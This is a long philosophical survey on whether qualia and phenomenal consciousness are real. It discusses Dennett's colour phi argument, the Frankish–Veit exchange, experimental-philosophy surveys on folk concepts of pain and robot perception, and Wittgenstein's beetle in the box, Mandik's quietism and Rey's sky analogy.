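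In 2007 Chalmers raised a related problem by asking whether a zombie twin of Mary would have phenomenal concepts. If the twin would, the concepts don't explain how Mary knows something about herself that the twin doesn't. If the twin wouldn't, the physical facts don't guarantee that a person has such concepts, and a materialist has to explain them as well. A materialist should probably say that the twin would have the concepts and feel the same gap, but deny that Mary knows anything more, because on this view a physical duplicate of Mary would have the same feelings and so wouldn't be a zombie. This reply is consistent, but it means that the strategy can't give anyone a reason to believe in feelings and only lets people who already believe in them avoid dualism.

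### Cartesian materialism and the colour phi experiment

Dennett thought that materialists who believe in qualia usually keep more of Descartes's picture than they realise. Descartes noticed that people have two eyes but see one scene, and he inferred that the signals must come together somewhere in the brain before they reach the soul. He chose the pineal gland because he thought it was the only part of the brain that doesn't come in a pair. If there is no soul to receive the signals, they don't need to meet. But Dennett thought that many people still believe in "a crucial finish line or boundary somewhere in the brain", where contents become conscious in the order in which they arrive. He called this view Cartesian materialism. The line could run through a scattered network instead of being at a single spot.

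His main evidence against the finish line was the colour phi experiment, which the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau carried out in the 1970s. For example, a red spot lights up for 150 milliseconds, and after 50 milliseconds of darkness a green spot lights up a short distance away for another 150. Viewers report seeing one spot move from the first place to the second and turn abruptly from red to green about halfway across.

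Nothing moved, and there was never any light at the halfway point. Viewers also say that the spot turned green before it reached the second place. But their brains had no information about green until the second spot lit up, 200 milliseconds after the start, and the experimenter could have chosen another colour.

Dennett described two explanations, which he called Orwellian and Stalinesque. In the Orwellian one, the viewer accurately experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, but her brain immediately replaces the memory with a false one of a moving spot. In the Stalinesque one, named after Stalin's staged trials, her brain makes up the movement between the spots after the green one arrives and before she is conscious of either, so she correctly remembers an inaccurate experience.

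The two explanations can give the same account of what happens in the brain and when. They also predict the same report, because in either case the viewer now remembers a moving spot. They differ only on whether the brain edits the information before or after it becomes conscious. Dennett concluded that there is no fact about which is right, and so no exact moment at which the information becomes conscious.

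Many philosophers object to the last step, in which Dennett infers that neither explanation is true rather than the other from the premise that no test could decide between them. Someone who thinks there can be facts that no test could reveal will reject this inference. A reductive realist can also argue that a test could decide. Suppose neuroscientists have established, from clear cases that everyone agrees about, that experiencing movement is a certain kind of activity in the visual cortex. They could then check whether activity of the kind that goes with a still red spot came first. They may find that the activity builds up gradually and that the question has no sharp answer. But that would not show that there are no experiences, just as the lack of an exact moment at which a man becomes bald does not show that there are no bald men.

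Block, Shoemaker and Tye each made a version of the complaint that Dennett was attacking a position nobody held. Dennett conceded that perhaps nobody explicitly endorsed Cartesian materialism, but he thought its imagery kept recurring. Block offered an alternative he called Cartesian modularism, on which the contents of experience are spread over different parts of the brain. Colour might become conscious in one place and movement in another, without the two being brought together in one place.

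Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie accepted the label in "A Defence of Cartesian Materialism" (1999). They argued that Dennett assumes the brain first encodes a content and then does something further to make it conscious. They suggested that in a network of neurons the encoding may itself be the experience, which begins when the network settles into a stable pattern. The experience then has a beginning but needs no inner observer. Because settling takes time, a green light that arrives in the meantime can affect the final pattern, so the viewer's first and only experience may be of a moving spot.

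O'Brien and Opie's view keeps little of Descartes. It has no soul, no single place where everything comes together, and no inner observer. It does share his belief that there is a fact about what a person is experiencing at a given moment, even if she can't report it. An illusionist may reject that belief, but it isn't distinctively dualist. People also suppose that there is a fact about what a sleeping dog's heart is doing, though the dog can't report it.

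### Blackmore on the neuroscience of consciousness

If Cartesian materialism is a picture rather than a doctrine, we should look for it in what researchers do. Blackmore (2016), in *Delusions of consciousness*, thinks that many of them are Cartesian materialists who firmly deny it, and that unnoticed dualist assumptions lead them to ask the wrong questions.

Blackmore, a British psychologist, traces the mistake to how people check on themselves. People who ask "Am I conscious now?" will answer yes, and they conclude that they are conscious in this way all the time. Blackmore compares this to inferring that the light in a fridge is always on because it is on whenever the door is open. While climbing a steep flight of steps, she asked herself what she had been conscious of a moment before, and she remembered hearing her steps and feeling the sun on her shoulders. Then she remembered that two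 steps earlier she had looked at her watch and worked out that she was on schedule. She could recall this vividly, but she couldn't say whether it had been conscious at the time. She thinks there is no answer, because people attribute consciousness to a brain process when they ask about it, and it was neither conscious nor unconscious before that.

She applies this to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is local and unconscious, and a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Blackmore thinks that most people read this in a Cartesian way, on which the broadcast makes a content conscious by giving it a felt quality, though nobody can explain how. She prefers a reading based on Dennett's comparison of consciousness with fame, on which nothing happens to the content beyond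 the broadcast, and being conscious is just being widely available.

She also thinks the search for the neural correlates of consciousness will fail, because researchers are looking for what distinguishes conscious brain processes from unconscious ones and nothing does. On her view, they can find the neural correlates of seeing a face or of asking oneself whether one is conscious, but not of a further ingredient that makes these processes conscious.

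The diagnosis of dualism fits a scientist who thinks that neurons produce a feeling as a kettle produces steam, but not every scientist who looks for neural correlates. Chemists first noticed that sodium chloride turned up wherever there was salt, and that didn't commit them to two substances. A reductive realist can also accept Blackmore's reading of the workspace and say that the broadcast is the feeling. The realist needn't think that anything magical happens to the content, but must still explain why that broadcast feels the way it does.

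Frankish makes a different point against Blackmore, who seems to accept that people have real sensations when they look for them. He argues that if they do, something about the brain, presumably something physical, makes it conscious at those moments, and scientists could check whether it is also there when the person isn't looking. So she should either allow that there may be facts about the watch or join him in denying phenomenal consciousness altogether. The argument seems sound, and reductive realists can consistently take the first option. Blackmore's uncertainty on the steps shows how little we can learn about the recent past from memory, and we might learn more from a better theory of the brain.

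### Frankish and Veit trade the charge

An exchange in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* shows how hard it is to say who is thinking like a dualist. Walter Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, argued in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023) that consciousness began more than 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period, when animals with complicated bodies had to choose between many possible actions. States that were good or bad for the animal, which he calls hedonic valence, let it compare these actions on a common scale, for example by weighing food against danger.

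Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, praises Veit's book and counts him as an ally, but finds "residual Cartesian influence" in it. Veit still uses the word "qualia", writes of "a commanding sensation", and says that a feeling could not do its job if it felt any other way. Frankish thinks this suggests that the animal feels the value of a state and is moved by the feeling. That would be a small Cartesian theatre, which Frankish calls a bureau de change, where the animal inspects its common currency. He says a tiny theatre is as much of a problem for a physicalist as a large one.

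He argues that natural selection is sensitive only to effects. Any state with the right effects would have served the Cambrian animal, whether or not that state had an intrinsic feel. If the feel does have effects, scientists can detect it and define it by what it does, so it isn't irreducibly subjective. Evolution therefore can't explain qualia as Block, Chalmers and Nagel understand them.

In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) replied that he doesn't think the feel adds anything to the function: "They are identical." On his view, an animal that feels bad is in a state that coordinates its whole body for action, and "feeling" describes what it is like to be that animal from the inside. His book had suggested that consciousness is something like a mixture of material and functional states, and Frankish asked what he could be identifying with these states: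 "How could something that is irreducibly subjective be identical with something that isn't?" Veit answered, "I do not cede definitional rights to Cartesians." By "qualia" he means the subjective feel of experience, whatever scientists discover it to be.

He then turned the charge on Frankish, writing that Frankish is the one "caught in Cartesian gravity" because he lets his opponents decide what the words mean and then avoids the words. Biologists once thought that living things needed a vital spark and that each species had an unchanging essence. They gave up both ideas but still speak of life and of lions. In a popular summary, *What is consciousness?*, Veit adds that changing the vocabulary hasn't even worked, since critics still accuse illusionists of explaining consciousness away.

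Veit has the better argument about identity. Frankish's question has only one answer because he has put "irreducibly" into it. He is using the incompatibility premise as a definition, which a reductive realist rejects. But Frankish has a reasonable point about the words. People who disagree about lions can go and look at one, but nobody can look at somebody else's qualia. He also notes that Block introduced "phenomenal consciousness" specifically to contrast it with consciousness as a function, so readers may well misunderstand a biologist who uses it for a function. This counts against "qualia" and "phenomenal" more than against "feeling", which nobody coined for a theory. Veit is wrong if he thinks Frankish denies pains and pleasures. Frankish says they are real and that people should rethink what they are.

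Most of their disagreement is therefore about vocabulary. Veit has even called himself an illusionist in the past. The remaining difficulty is his claim that his evolutionary theory is compatible with dualism and panpsychism. If it is, the theory can be true whether or not feelings are functions. To show that they are, he needs the sort of evidence that Prinz and Papineau describe, such as evidence that the feeling has the same causes and effects as the state that coordinates the animal. Until he has it, Frankish is right to say that readers may fill the gap with "intrinsically motivating qualia".

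### Is a dualism of concepts a kind of dualism?

Conceptual dualism, the view that people have two kinds of concept for one property, may have little in common with dualism beyond the name. A lost hiker may know from her map that a village called Ashby lies beside a river, and not know that she is in it. No further study of the map will tell her that *this* is Ashby. When she finds out, she has learned something important, but nobody concludes that there are two villages, or that hers has a special property of being here that cartographers can't detect.

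Conceptual dualists also avoid the dualism of features that Feyerabend thought materialists could not escape, because they deny that pains have non-physical features to pass on to the brain. Balog's account also answers Smart's worry that people must pick out their pains by some further property, since on that account they pick out a pain by using the pain itself.

The conceptual dualist also avoids the property dualist's trouble explaining how an ache can make someone reach for a pill. On her view, there is one state with one set of effects, and people can describe that state in two ways. So conceptual dualism isn't dualism in the sense that gave materialists their reason for rejecting dualism.

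Balog makes two admissions that illusionists can use. The first is that her view and a property dualism on which feelings have no physical effects fit common sense and science equally well, which she calls a stand-off. Anyone who prefers her view therefore needs another reason, such as that it has fewer kinds of property. An illusionist will ask why a preference for fewer kinds of property doesn't lead her to drop felt qualities as well.

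Her answer, which is the second admission, is that she can't be wrong about having feelings, and that her knowledge of them is "a special case of Descartes's Cogito", the argument that he must exist because he is thinking. When she attends to her anger, her awareness contains the anger, so the anger must be there. She thinks evidence that people make mistakes about their motives or peripheral vision doesn't apply to an experience they are attending to now.

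So the reductive realist who argues this way does keep Descartes's doctrine about self-knowledge, as Strawson does. But the argument proves less than Balog needs. If her awareness of anger contains a certain state, then that state exists, but it may not be as she takes it to be. As a materialist, she has to say that people who feel sure their anger isn't physical are wrong about it, even while they attend to it. Illusionists agree that the state exists and that people are wrong about it, but think the mistake goes further.

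A reductive realist does not need the Cogito. She can say that people are usually right about which of their present experiences are alike, that they have no special insight into what experiences are, and that the existence of felt qualities is a well-supported belief rather than a certainty. Frankish will answer that this is the thin notion he calls diet qualia, and that it amounts only to a disposition to make judgements. But he can no longer say that she borrowed it from Descartes, who claimed much more knowledge of his own mind than she does of hers.

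## What experiments show about ordinary beliefs on consciousness

Eliminativists may be denying something most people believe about their pains, or only a theory some philosophers hold about pain. Since 2008, some philosophers have used questionnaires to try to find out which.

### Does introspection make experience seem strange?

Mandik, who thinks talk of qualia is too ill-defined to affirm or deny, doubts that there is a widespread illusion for illusionists to explain. An illusion fools most people who encounter it, but Mandik thinks that when people outside philosophy departments look inward, few judge that their experiences have inexplicable properties, and most would call their experiences perfectly ordinary.

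Frankish agrees that introspection isn't enough and that people must also learn the phenomenality language game. But he thinks that many people know its moves and that children invent some of them unaided. A child might wonder whether grass looks to her friend the way tomatoes look to her. Once people have been introduced to the game and have reflected a little, Frankish says, they reliably conclude that experiences have phenomenal properties and that these pose a hard problem. He compares this to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which people misjudge a contestant's chances of winning by switching doors. People need some grasp of probability to make that mistake, but it is still an illusion.

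Frankish cites no studies of children here, and the child in the example concludes only that her experience of grass is private. The incompatibility premise requires her to conclude that it is non-physical.

### A robot that sees red

Philosophers often say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone who has it. Wyrwa (2022) collects statements of this kind in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, including Goff's remark that almost everyone believes there is something it is like to be a hamster, but nothing it is like to be a rock.

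Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested the idea. If people notice a felt quality that seeing red and feeling pain have in common, they should treat the two alike when they decide what a machine can do. Some participants read about Jimmy, a simple robot that does not look human, which picks out a red box from among boxes of other colours and puts it in front of a door. Others read that the red box gave Jimmy an electric shock, and that the robot did not try to move it again. Further groups read the same stories about an undergraduate called Timmy. Each participant answered one question, such as "Did Jimmy see red?", on a scale from 1 (clearly no) through 4 (not sure) to 7 (clearly yes). Sytsma and Machery analysed online answers from 603 people and counted 372 of them as philosophers, because they had graduate training in philosophy or were taking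 or had completed an undergraduate major in it. The average answers were:

| Who answered | Timmy saw red | Jimmy saw red | Timmy felt pain | Jimmy felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 3.48 | 6.44 | 2.02 |
| Others | 5.98 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 2.54 |

Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and other people whether a robot saw red and whether it felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny both, although their average answer on seeing red was only a little below "not sure". Other people said that the robot saw red but felt no pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. When a later project tried to replicate forty studies in experimental philosophy, including this one, non-philosophers were again more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

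Sytsma and Machery first suggested that ordinary people distinguish mental states that are pleasant or unpleasant from those that are neither. In a further experiment, non-philosophers tended to agree that Jimmy could smell isoamyl acetate, an unfamiliar chemical (5.31), but were unsure about bananas (4.11) and vomit (4.15). Sytsma later replaced this explanation with what he calls the naive view, on which people think of colours as features of objects and pains as features of bodies, and think that both can exist unnoticed.

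If the naive view is right, ordinary people's beliefs are far from those of Descartes, who held that redness is not in the cherry and pain is not in the wrist. An eliminativist who tells them that there is no inner redness is denying something they never believed in. They might learn to believe in it, though, since one move in Frankish's language game is to report, as a scientific finding, that colours are really "in" us.

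### What people meant by "see"

Several critics objected that "see red" is ambiguous. Philosophers may have taken it to mean having a certain experience, and non-philosophers to mean detecting a colour, which a robot with a camera can do. If so, non-philosophers could have the concept of phenomenal consciousness without using it to answer the question.

Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols let participants tick any of several statements about a robot or a human, including "Jimmy detected green" and "Jimmy saw green". For the robot, 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) ticked "saw", compared with 16 of 28 (57 per cent) for the human. They concluded that people in Sytsma and Machery's earlier study had said the robot saw red because they were given no better way to report that it had processed the colour.

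In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma points out that something must have gone wrong if barely half the participants would say that a normal undergraduate saw the colour he had just picked out. When Sytsma ran a similar version with 90 people, 42 per cent ticked "saw" for the robot. The original list of answers had also mixed "saw green" with phrases such as "located the green box". When he made the phrases match, slightly more than half the participants ticked that the robot "saw the blue box".

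Sytsma's replications show that the 28 per cent figure was too low, but they don't remove the ambiguity. He suspects that people treat "detected" and "saw" as synonyms in this setting and so tick only one of them. If they do, "saw" here means what the critics said it meant. But the critics still have to show that people also use "see" in a richer sense, and the experiment gives no evidence of that.

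Another critic, Brian Talbot, objected that people had answered without thinking. Sytsma and Machery replied with three experiments. In one, they compared people's answers with their scores on a test of reflective thinking. In another, they gave that test first to make people more reflective. In the third, they printed the story in hard-to-read type to slow people down. Each time, most participants said that the robot saw the colour.

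Sytsma and Ozdemir's cross-cultural study, *No Problem* (2019), found the same pattern of responses whether participants read "see red" and "feel pain" or "experience red" and "experience pain". But Sytsma and Machery had warned that in everyday English an experience is usually a significant encounter, such as meeting a bear in the woods. Sytsma and Fischer (2023) also report doubts about whether the ordinary word "experience" expresses the philosophers' concept. So changing the verb does not guarantee that participants were thinking about felt qualities.

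In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers (2020) suggests in reply that people might have separate concepts of particular felt states without one concept that covers them all. Wyrwa answers that philosophers had claimed the general feature was obvious. The answer is fair, but Chalmers's suggestion matters more for eliminativism. If people think of pain as non-physical, an eliminativist who denies such pains contradicts a common belief, whatever people think about red.

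### Is the feeling of pain just brain activity?

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (2021), chose pain because it seemed the state most likely to make people resist a physical explanation. In the first of four studies, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that where in the region the activity occurs determines whether the pain is throbbing or stabbing. They also read a matching story about water and H₂O. They then rated on a six-point scale whether activity in the region fully explains the properties of pain, and whether the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. About 80 per cent agreed with each claim, and participants were about as willing to reduce pain to brain activity as water to its chemical composition.

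The scientific story might have led people to agree, so Díaz gave 64 other people the full story, a shorter one or none. The amount of information made no significant difference. People now agreed somewhat more readily about water than about pain, but 77 per cent still said that the feeling of pain is just brain activity.

Answers differed when Díaz raised the philosophical question. Another 60 people read that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, that the relation between them has been debated for centuries, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Of this group, 47 per cent agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, and 57 per cent that pain is just brain activity. Díaz and two assistants judged that, of the 26 who rejected the identity, 15 gave a reason about pain, such as that it is more than neural activity, and 15 gave a reason about the state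 of science, with some giving both. The coders often disagreed, so these counts of reasons are rough.

Frankish could call this a one-paragraph introduction to the language game, and it did shift people's answers. But the answers moved to the middle of the scale, where a modest person might also move after hearing that experts have disagreed for centuries. Half the participants held out, so the effect was weaker than the reliable conversion Frankish describes, though most players get much more than one paragraph.

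In the last study, Díaz asked 119 people whether pain and brain activity are different things, and combined their answers with those to earlier questions. On the combined scale, 41 per cent leaned towards thinking that there is a problem about consciousness, 48 per cent leaned against, and the rest were in the middle. People who thought the science in the story was good or complete were less likely to see a problem. A tendency to look inward made no significant difference. This seems to support Mandik, but Díaz measured the tendency with statements such as "I find examination of my feelings useful in solving personal problems", and people can regularly examine their feelings without attending to how red looks to them.

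Díaz concludes that people who see a hard problem are responding to gaps in the science, and that there probably is no such problem. But the influence could run the other way, because someone who thinks that no brain process could be a pain will naturally find the research incomplete. A question can also be a good one even if most people have never asked it, as with the question of why the sky is dark at night.

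The studies are evidence against Feyerabend's view that common-sense mental notions are essentially non-physical. Most of Díaz's participants applied the word "pain" to a brain state without apparent difficulty. The studies are weaker evidence against Papineau, because a person can agree with a statement on a form and still feel that it can't be right. Papineau himself finds it almost impossible to believe that pain is identical to a brain state, but as a physicalist he would presumably have ticked "agree".

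### Souls, digestion and what philosophers think

People seem less willing to call consciousness as a whole physical. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano asked people whether consciousness and digestion are each made up of something physical, whether the physical parts are necessary and sufficient for each, and whether each interacts with the physical world. People generally described digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed and related to how strongly they believed in an immortal soul. Metzgar and colleagues conclude that physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes are both common.

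These results are compatible with Díaz's. "Consciousness" can suggest the self, thought or whatever might survive death, and a person can believe that her soul will go to heaven while believing that her toothache is in her nerves. Her belief in a soul puts her closer to Descartes than most modern philosophers are, but she need not believe in qualia, so an eliminativist who refutes property dualism has not challenged her view. Her belief in a soul is also poor evidence that she thinks of the toothache as private and ineffable.

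Some trained philosophers also hold non-physicalist views. Tallis's *Cut-Price Dualism* reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of English-speaking philosophers, which David Bourget and Chalmers conducted, 22 per cent favoured dualism about consciousness and more than half favoured materialism. So if the non-physical picture is a philosophers' theory, most philosophers do not accept it. The figures do not show how many accept the incompatibility premise, because dualists and eliminativists both accept it but answer the survey differently.

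### Who loses if the intuition is rare?

One of the main reasons people give for believing in consciousness is that it is obvious. Ozdemir (2022), in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, argues that the surveys undermine this reason and leave realists with a "reverse meta-problem". Chalmers had asked why people think consciousness poses a problem, whereas Ozdemir asks why anyone should believe in phenomenal consciousness when so few people have the intuitions that support it.

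A realist can answer that she relies on her own headache and doesn't need most people to agree with her. The argument is stronger against a realist who says that illusionists deny common sense. Owesen (2021), in *Language on Holiday and the Philosophy of Mind*, concludes more cautiously that there is no compelling evidence that ordinary people believe in phenomenality. For now, common sense supports neither realism nor eliminativism.

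If these intuitions were rare, illusionists would also have trouble explaining it. Graziano attributes people's certainty that they are conscious to a model of attention that every human brain supposedly builds, and Kammerer appeals to an inborn theory of perception. If the illusion comes from such sources, it should be nearly universal. Irvine notes that there is very little evidence either way, but she takes seriously the possibility that some people do not find consciousness problematic at all, which she says fits badly with current explanations. Frankish's language game leaves more room for variation, because people can learn it to different degrees. But the more the illusion depends on teaching, the more it looks like a mistaken theory that some people have learned rather than something every brain produces.

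The teaching need not come from Descartes. Frankish, drawing on Garfield, points out that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu argued long before modern science that people wrongly divide experience into a subjective and an objective side. People around Vasubandhu presumably made this mistake, since he would otherwise have had little reason to argue against it.

### What a questionnaire can show about a concept

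Small changes in wording can change the results of these studies. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people would say a company "is upset about the court's recent ruling" but not that it "is feeling upset". They took this as evidence that people distinguish felt states from other mental states. When later researchers gave the two kinds of sentence the same structure, the difference in people's responses disappeared.

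Wyrwa also objects, more generally, that two examples are too few. Seeing red and feeling pain are both automatic, and both can carry information that matters for survival, so people who treated them alike might have been responding to either feature. Wyrwa looked at sixteen papers and found none in which participants were asked about thoughts or the sense of self, which philosophers such as Chalmers also count as conscious. On this view, a proper test would include every kind of state that philosophers call phenomenal, along with mental states that they don't. People would count as having the concept only if they sorted all of these states as philosophers do.

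This may be too strict. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thoughts have a feel of their own, so some of them would fail. Wyrwa is more convincing about the opposite danger, that an experimenter who explains what to look for ends up teaching the concept. For instance, Anthony Peressini first told his participants that "experiencers" have an inner life and that there is something it is like to be them. Their answers show that people can learn the distinction quickly, but don't show that they already drew it before the experiment.

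The fact that people already say "what it's like" doesn't settle the matter either. Owesen argues that the phrase has a technical meaning in philosophy, so ordinary uses of it are no evidence of belief in phenomenal consciousness. Niikawa follows philosophers who think it is ordinary English and take it to mean roughly that a person feels some way. On that reading, someone who asks what it is like to be stung by a wasp believes in feelings, but her question doesn't imply that they are non-physical.

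Even a perfect survey of what people believe would not show which beliefs are part of a concept, because even a common belief may not be. People once believed that the Earth stands still, but they did not conclude that there was no Earth when they learned that it moves, as they concluded that there were no witches when they stopped believing in magic. To find out whether "pain" is like "the Earth" or like "witch", researchers would have to tell people that every pain has turned out to be entirely physical and then ask whether there are any pains. Díaz came close to asking this. Most of his participants accepted that the feeling of pain is just brain activity, while calling it a feeling of pain.

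## Refusing either to affirm or to deny qualia

Díaz's participants could talk about pain without having a view about qualia, and some philosophers think everyone should do the same. They think "Are there qualia?" is a bad question that people ask only because they already picture the mind as dualists do, and that answering "no" accepts the question as much as answering "yes" does. Ryle took this attitude to the question of whether there are minds, but his approach worked badly for sensations. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote about sensations directly.

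### The beetle in the box

In *Philosophical Investigations, Sec. 293*, Wittgenstein answers someone who claims to know what pain is only from his own case. He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Each person can see only into his own box, and claims to have learned from that alone what a beetle is. People might have different things in their boxes, or things that constantly change. But suppose the word "beetle" is useful to these people. They might, for example, ask after one another's beetles and let a neighbour off work when his beetle is bad. They would do this in the same way whatever was in the boxes, so the word isn't the name of a thing in a box. Wittgenstein adds that the box "might even be empty". He says that one can "divide through" by the thing in it, much as one can divide both sides of 3a = 3b by 3 and still have a = b.

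Wittgenstein concludes only that if "pain" is a name for a private object, the object drops out as irrelevant. But pain is obviously relevant to how people use the word, since they use it to get help and doctors use it to choose a treatment. So he is arguing that "pain" doesn't work as a name for a private object, not that pains don't exist or don't matter.

A dualist may reply that a person can at least give the word a meaning for herself, by attending to the feeling and naming it. Wittgenstein imagines a man who tries this by writing "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation that has no outward signs. He should write "S" only when the same sensation comes back, but he can only go by whether it seems the same to him. Wittgenstein held that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it, so nobody can follow a rule privately. The man therefore can't be right or wrong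 about "S", and the letter means nothing. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes a related remark, in which Wittgenstein answers the claim that nobody else can have my pains by saying that stressing the word "this" doesn't settle what would count as the same pain.

The diary argument isn't decisive, because people often have to trust their memories without being able to check them. A man who was alone on a mountain years ago may correctly remember that it snowed at noon, even if nobody can now confirm it. But somebody else could have been there to see the snow, whereas nobody else could ever inspect a quale in the strong sense, so the argument is still a difficulty for qualia of that kind. It is no difficulty for a realist who says that people learn the word "pain" from stubbed toes and burns. Wittgenstein says that other people can understand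 a person's words for sensations if those words are connected with natural expressions of the sensations, such as crying out.

### "Not a nothing either"

In section 304 of the same book, Wittgenstein rejects the view that there is only the crying out, though all this can make him sound like a behaviourist who holds it. An imaginary critic asks him to admit that pain behaviour with pain differs from pain behaviour without it, and he answers that no difference could be greater. When the critic complains that he still keeps concluding that the sensation itself is a nothing, Wittgenstein denies it and says that the sensation is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He had concluded only that a nothing would do just as well as "a something about which nothing can be said".

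A sensation is not a something, because it isn't an object like the beetle, which its owner inspects and labels, but it is not a nothing either, because people really are in pain, and an actor who groans on stage is not. Wittgenstein thinks the idea of an inner object comes from misreading ordinary talk. In the passages on rules in *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, he mentions a man who as a child was amazed that a tailor could "sew a dress", because he thought this meant making the whole dress by sewing one thread to another. People also say "I have a pain" just as they say "I have a coin", and a philosopher may infer that a pain is a thing that only its owner has access to.

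Dennett complained that Wittgenstein had stopped short of denying qualia outright. If nothing anyone says depends on what is in the box in Wittgenstein's beetle example, Dennett saw no reason to avoid saying whether it contains anything. In "Quining Qualia" he wrote that materialists make a tactical error when they tell their opponents that they can handle qualia and will only correct a few mistakes about them, and that they ought to say "What qualia?" instead.

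Dennett seems to be right about "qualia" but wrong about "pain". Philosophers made "qualia" a technical term and listed the features qualia are supposed to have, so denying that anything has them is a definite claim. Nobody introduced "pain" in that way. If it gets its meaning from how people use it, then people who say their toes hurt are often right, and "there are no pains" is false. If it got its meaning from a private object, nobody could know which object anyone else was denying. So Wittgenstein had a good reason neither to affirm nor to deny such an object.

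### Mandik's "No comment"

Mandik, a philosopher at William Paterson University, does not believe in phenomenal properties, but he thinks "qualia" and "phenomenal property" have too little content for anyone to say anything informative by affirming or denying that such things exist. He calls this view qualia quietism. When he imagines someone asking what he is refusing to affirm, deny or call an illusion, he answers "No comment" each time.

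Mandik starts with the word "phenomenal". Mathematicians and physicists define their technical terms, but philosophers explain "phenomenal" by offering synonyms such as "qualitative", "feely" and "what-it's-like". Mandik argues that none of these helps. "Qualitative" can't mean "having to do with qualities", because qualities are just properties and every state has some. "Feely" can't have its everyday sense, because people feel warmth and texture but don't feel the difference between blue and green. "What it's like" does occur in everyday speech, as when singers say that they know what it's like to fall in love, but Mandik sees little sign that they are crediting love with a peculiar kind of property. As far as he knows, only philosophers turn the phrase into "there is something it's like".

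A realist can try to break out of the circle by telling people to look inward and notice properties like *that*. Mandik thinks illusionists can't do this, because they believe there is nothing of the kind to point to. They can say that they are denying whatever realists believe in, but realists have no agreed definition, and for all anyone knows each of them means something different by "qualia". He therefore asks illusionists to say what the illusion is an illusion *of*. He wants only a statement of its content, like the statement that a thought is about cows, and not an explanation of how it comes to have that content, which is a hard problem for everyone.

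Frankish sometimes describes phenomenal properties as "magical" or "anomalous", and these ordinary words do break the circle. But Mandik denies that experiences seem that way to most people. In a real illusion such as the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines reliably look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. When a conjuror covers a ball with a cup and lifts it to show an empty table, the ball seems to vanish even to people who know it's a trick. George may wrongly think his keys are in his briefcase, and many people have wrongly believed that 1 is a prime number, but nobody would call these mistakes illusions. When Mandik sees something green, his experience doesn't seem to him to violate a law of nature. Someone who attends to a vivid blue while thinking about neurons may find the connection baffling, but Mandik thinks it takes a good deal of philosophy to get that far.

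Díaz's results give him some support, but they don't show that "phenomenal" is empty. Frankish answers that people learn its meaning from the phenomenality language game, not from a list of synonyms. He claims only that the resulting concept has enough content for a denial to mean something, not that it is fully coherent. This seems right, since a teacher can understand a child's incoherent idea of a largest whole number well enough to tell her that there isn't one. Frankish adds that illusionists can also look inward and point, provided they regard what they are pointing at as something the mind represents, not something real.

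Realists have also tried to answer Mandik. Doubtology's blog post *Qualifying Qualia* defends qualia with ideas from Kant and reports Mandik's verdict that the defence was circular, regressive, trivial and vacuous. It is hard for a realist to avoid all of these complaints at once. If she explains "qualia" with more terms of the same sort, her explanation is circular or never ends. If she uses everyday words, she may end up with a claim nobody doubts, such as that people see colours. Schwitzgebel's definition by example avoids the circle, and Mandik would presumably call it trivial, since he is willing to say that people have conscious experiences. But a definition that avoids contested assumptions can still have content, and people who agree on the examples can still ask what the examples have in common.

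### Consciousness and the sky

Mandik modelled his view on the philosopher Georges Rey's argument that nobody really believes in God, whatever people say. Mandik was similarly tempted to say that nobody is really under the illusion that there are phenomenal properties. Rey, however, thinks that people are under an illusion about consciousness. In *Taking Consciousness Seriously-- as an Illusion*, Rey (2016) points out that a desktop computer could run the processes that psychologists propose as conscious ones, and that most people wouldn't regard the computer as conscious. By "w-consciousness" (for "weak") he means what the computer would have, and by "s-consciousness" (for "strong") he means the further thing that people think humans have.

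Nobody can say what the further condition is or test for it. Rey thinks this has the awkward result that a person could wonder whether she meets it herself. Perhaps she has never been in pain and has only had all the thoughts and reactions that go with it. Rey calls this an "unwanted analgesia".

Rey explains where the idea of s-consciousness comes from by comparing "consciousness" with "the sky". People say that the sky is blue and that a kite is high in the sky, and they understand one another. Someone who concluded that the sky was an object and asked astronomers how much it weighs would be over-reading this talk. It would be almost as odd to announce that the sky doesn't exist, as though people had been wrong about the kite. Rey thinks philosophers over-read "consciousness" when they take it out of its everyday settings. He also thinks the over-reading has a deeper source in people's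 innate, involuntary responses to things that look and act like them, which they project onto the world as if they had detected a hidden property. Frankish reports that people are as sure that others have s-consciousness as that they have it themselves, although they can introspect only their own minds, and this is good support for Rey's view.

The comparison with the sky explains why both "yes" and "no" can sound wrong. But people lose nothing they care about when they learn that the sky isn't an object, whereas they object to hearing something similar about pain. Reading too much into a word doesn't explain that difference, so Rey's projection theory has to. He also admits that people can't entirely dispel the illusion, so he doesn't expect more careful talk to remove it.

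### Garfield and Vasubandhu

Jay Garfield, an American philosopher who works on Buddhist thought, argues against dividing experience into an inner subject and the objects that appear to it. He draws on a poem of thirty-eight verses traditionally attributed to the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu. His translation and commentary appear in Info-Buddhism's *Vasubandhu’s Treatise on the Three Natures*. The poem compares experience to a magic show in which a spell makes an elephant appear where there is none. According to the poem, people likewise seem to be subjects facing a world of objects, but this division is unreal.

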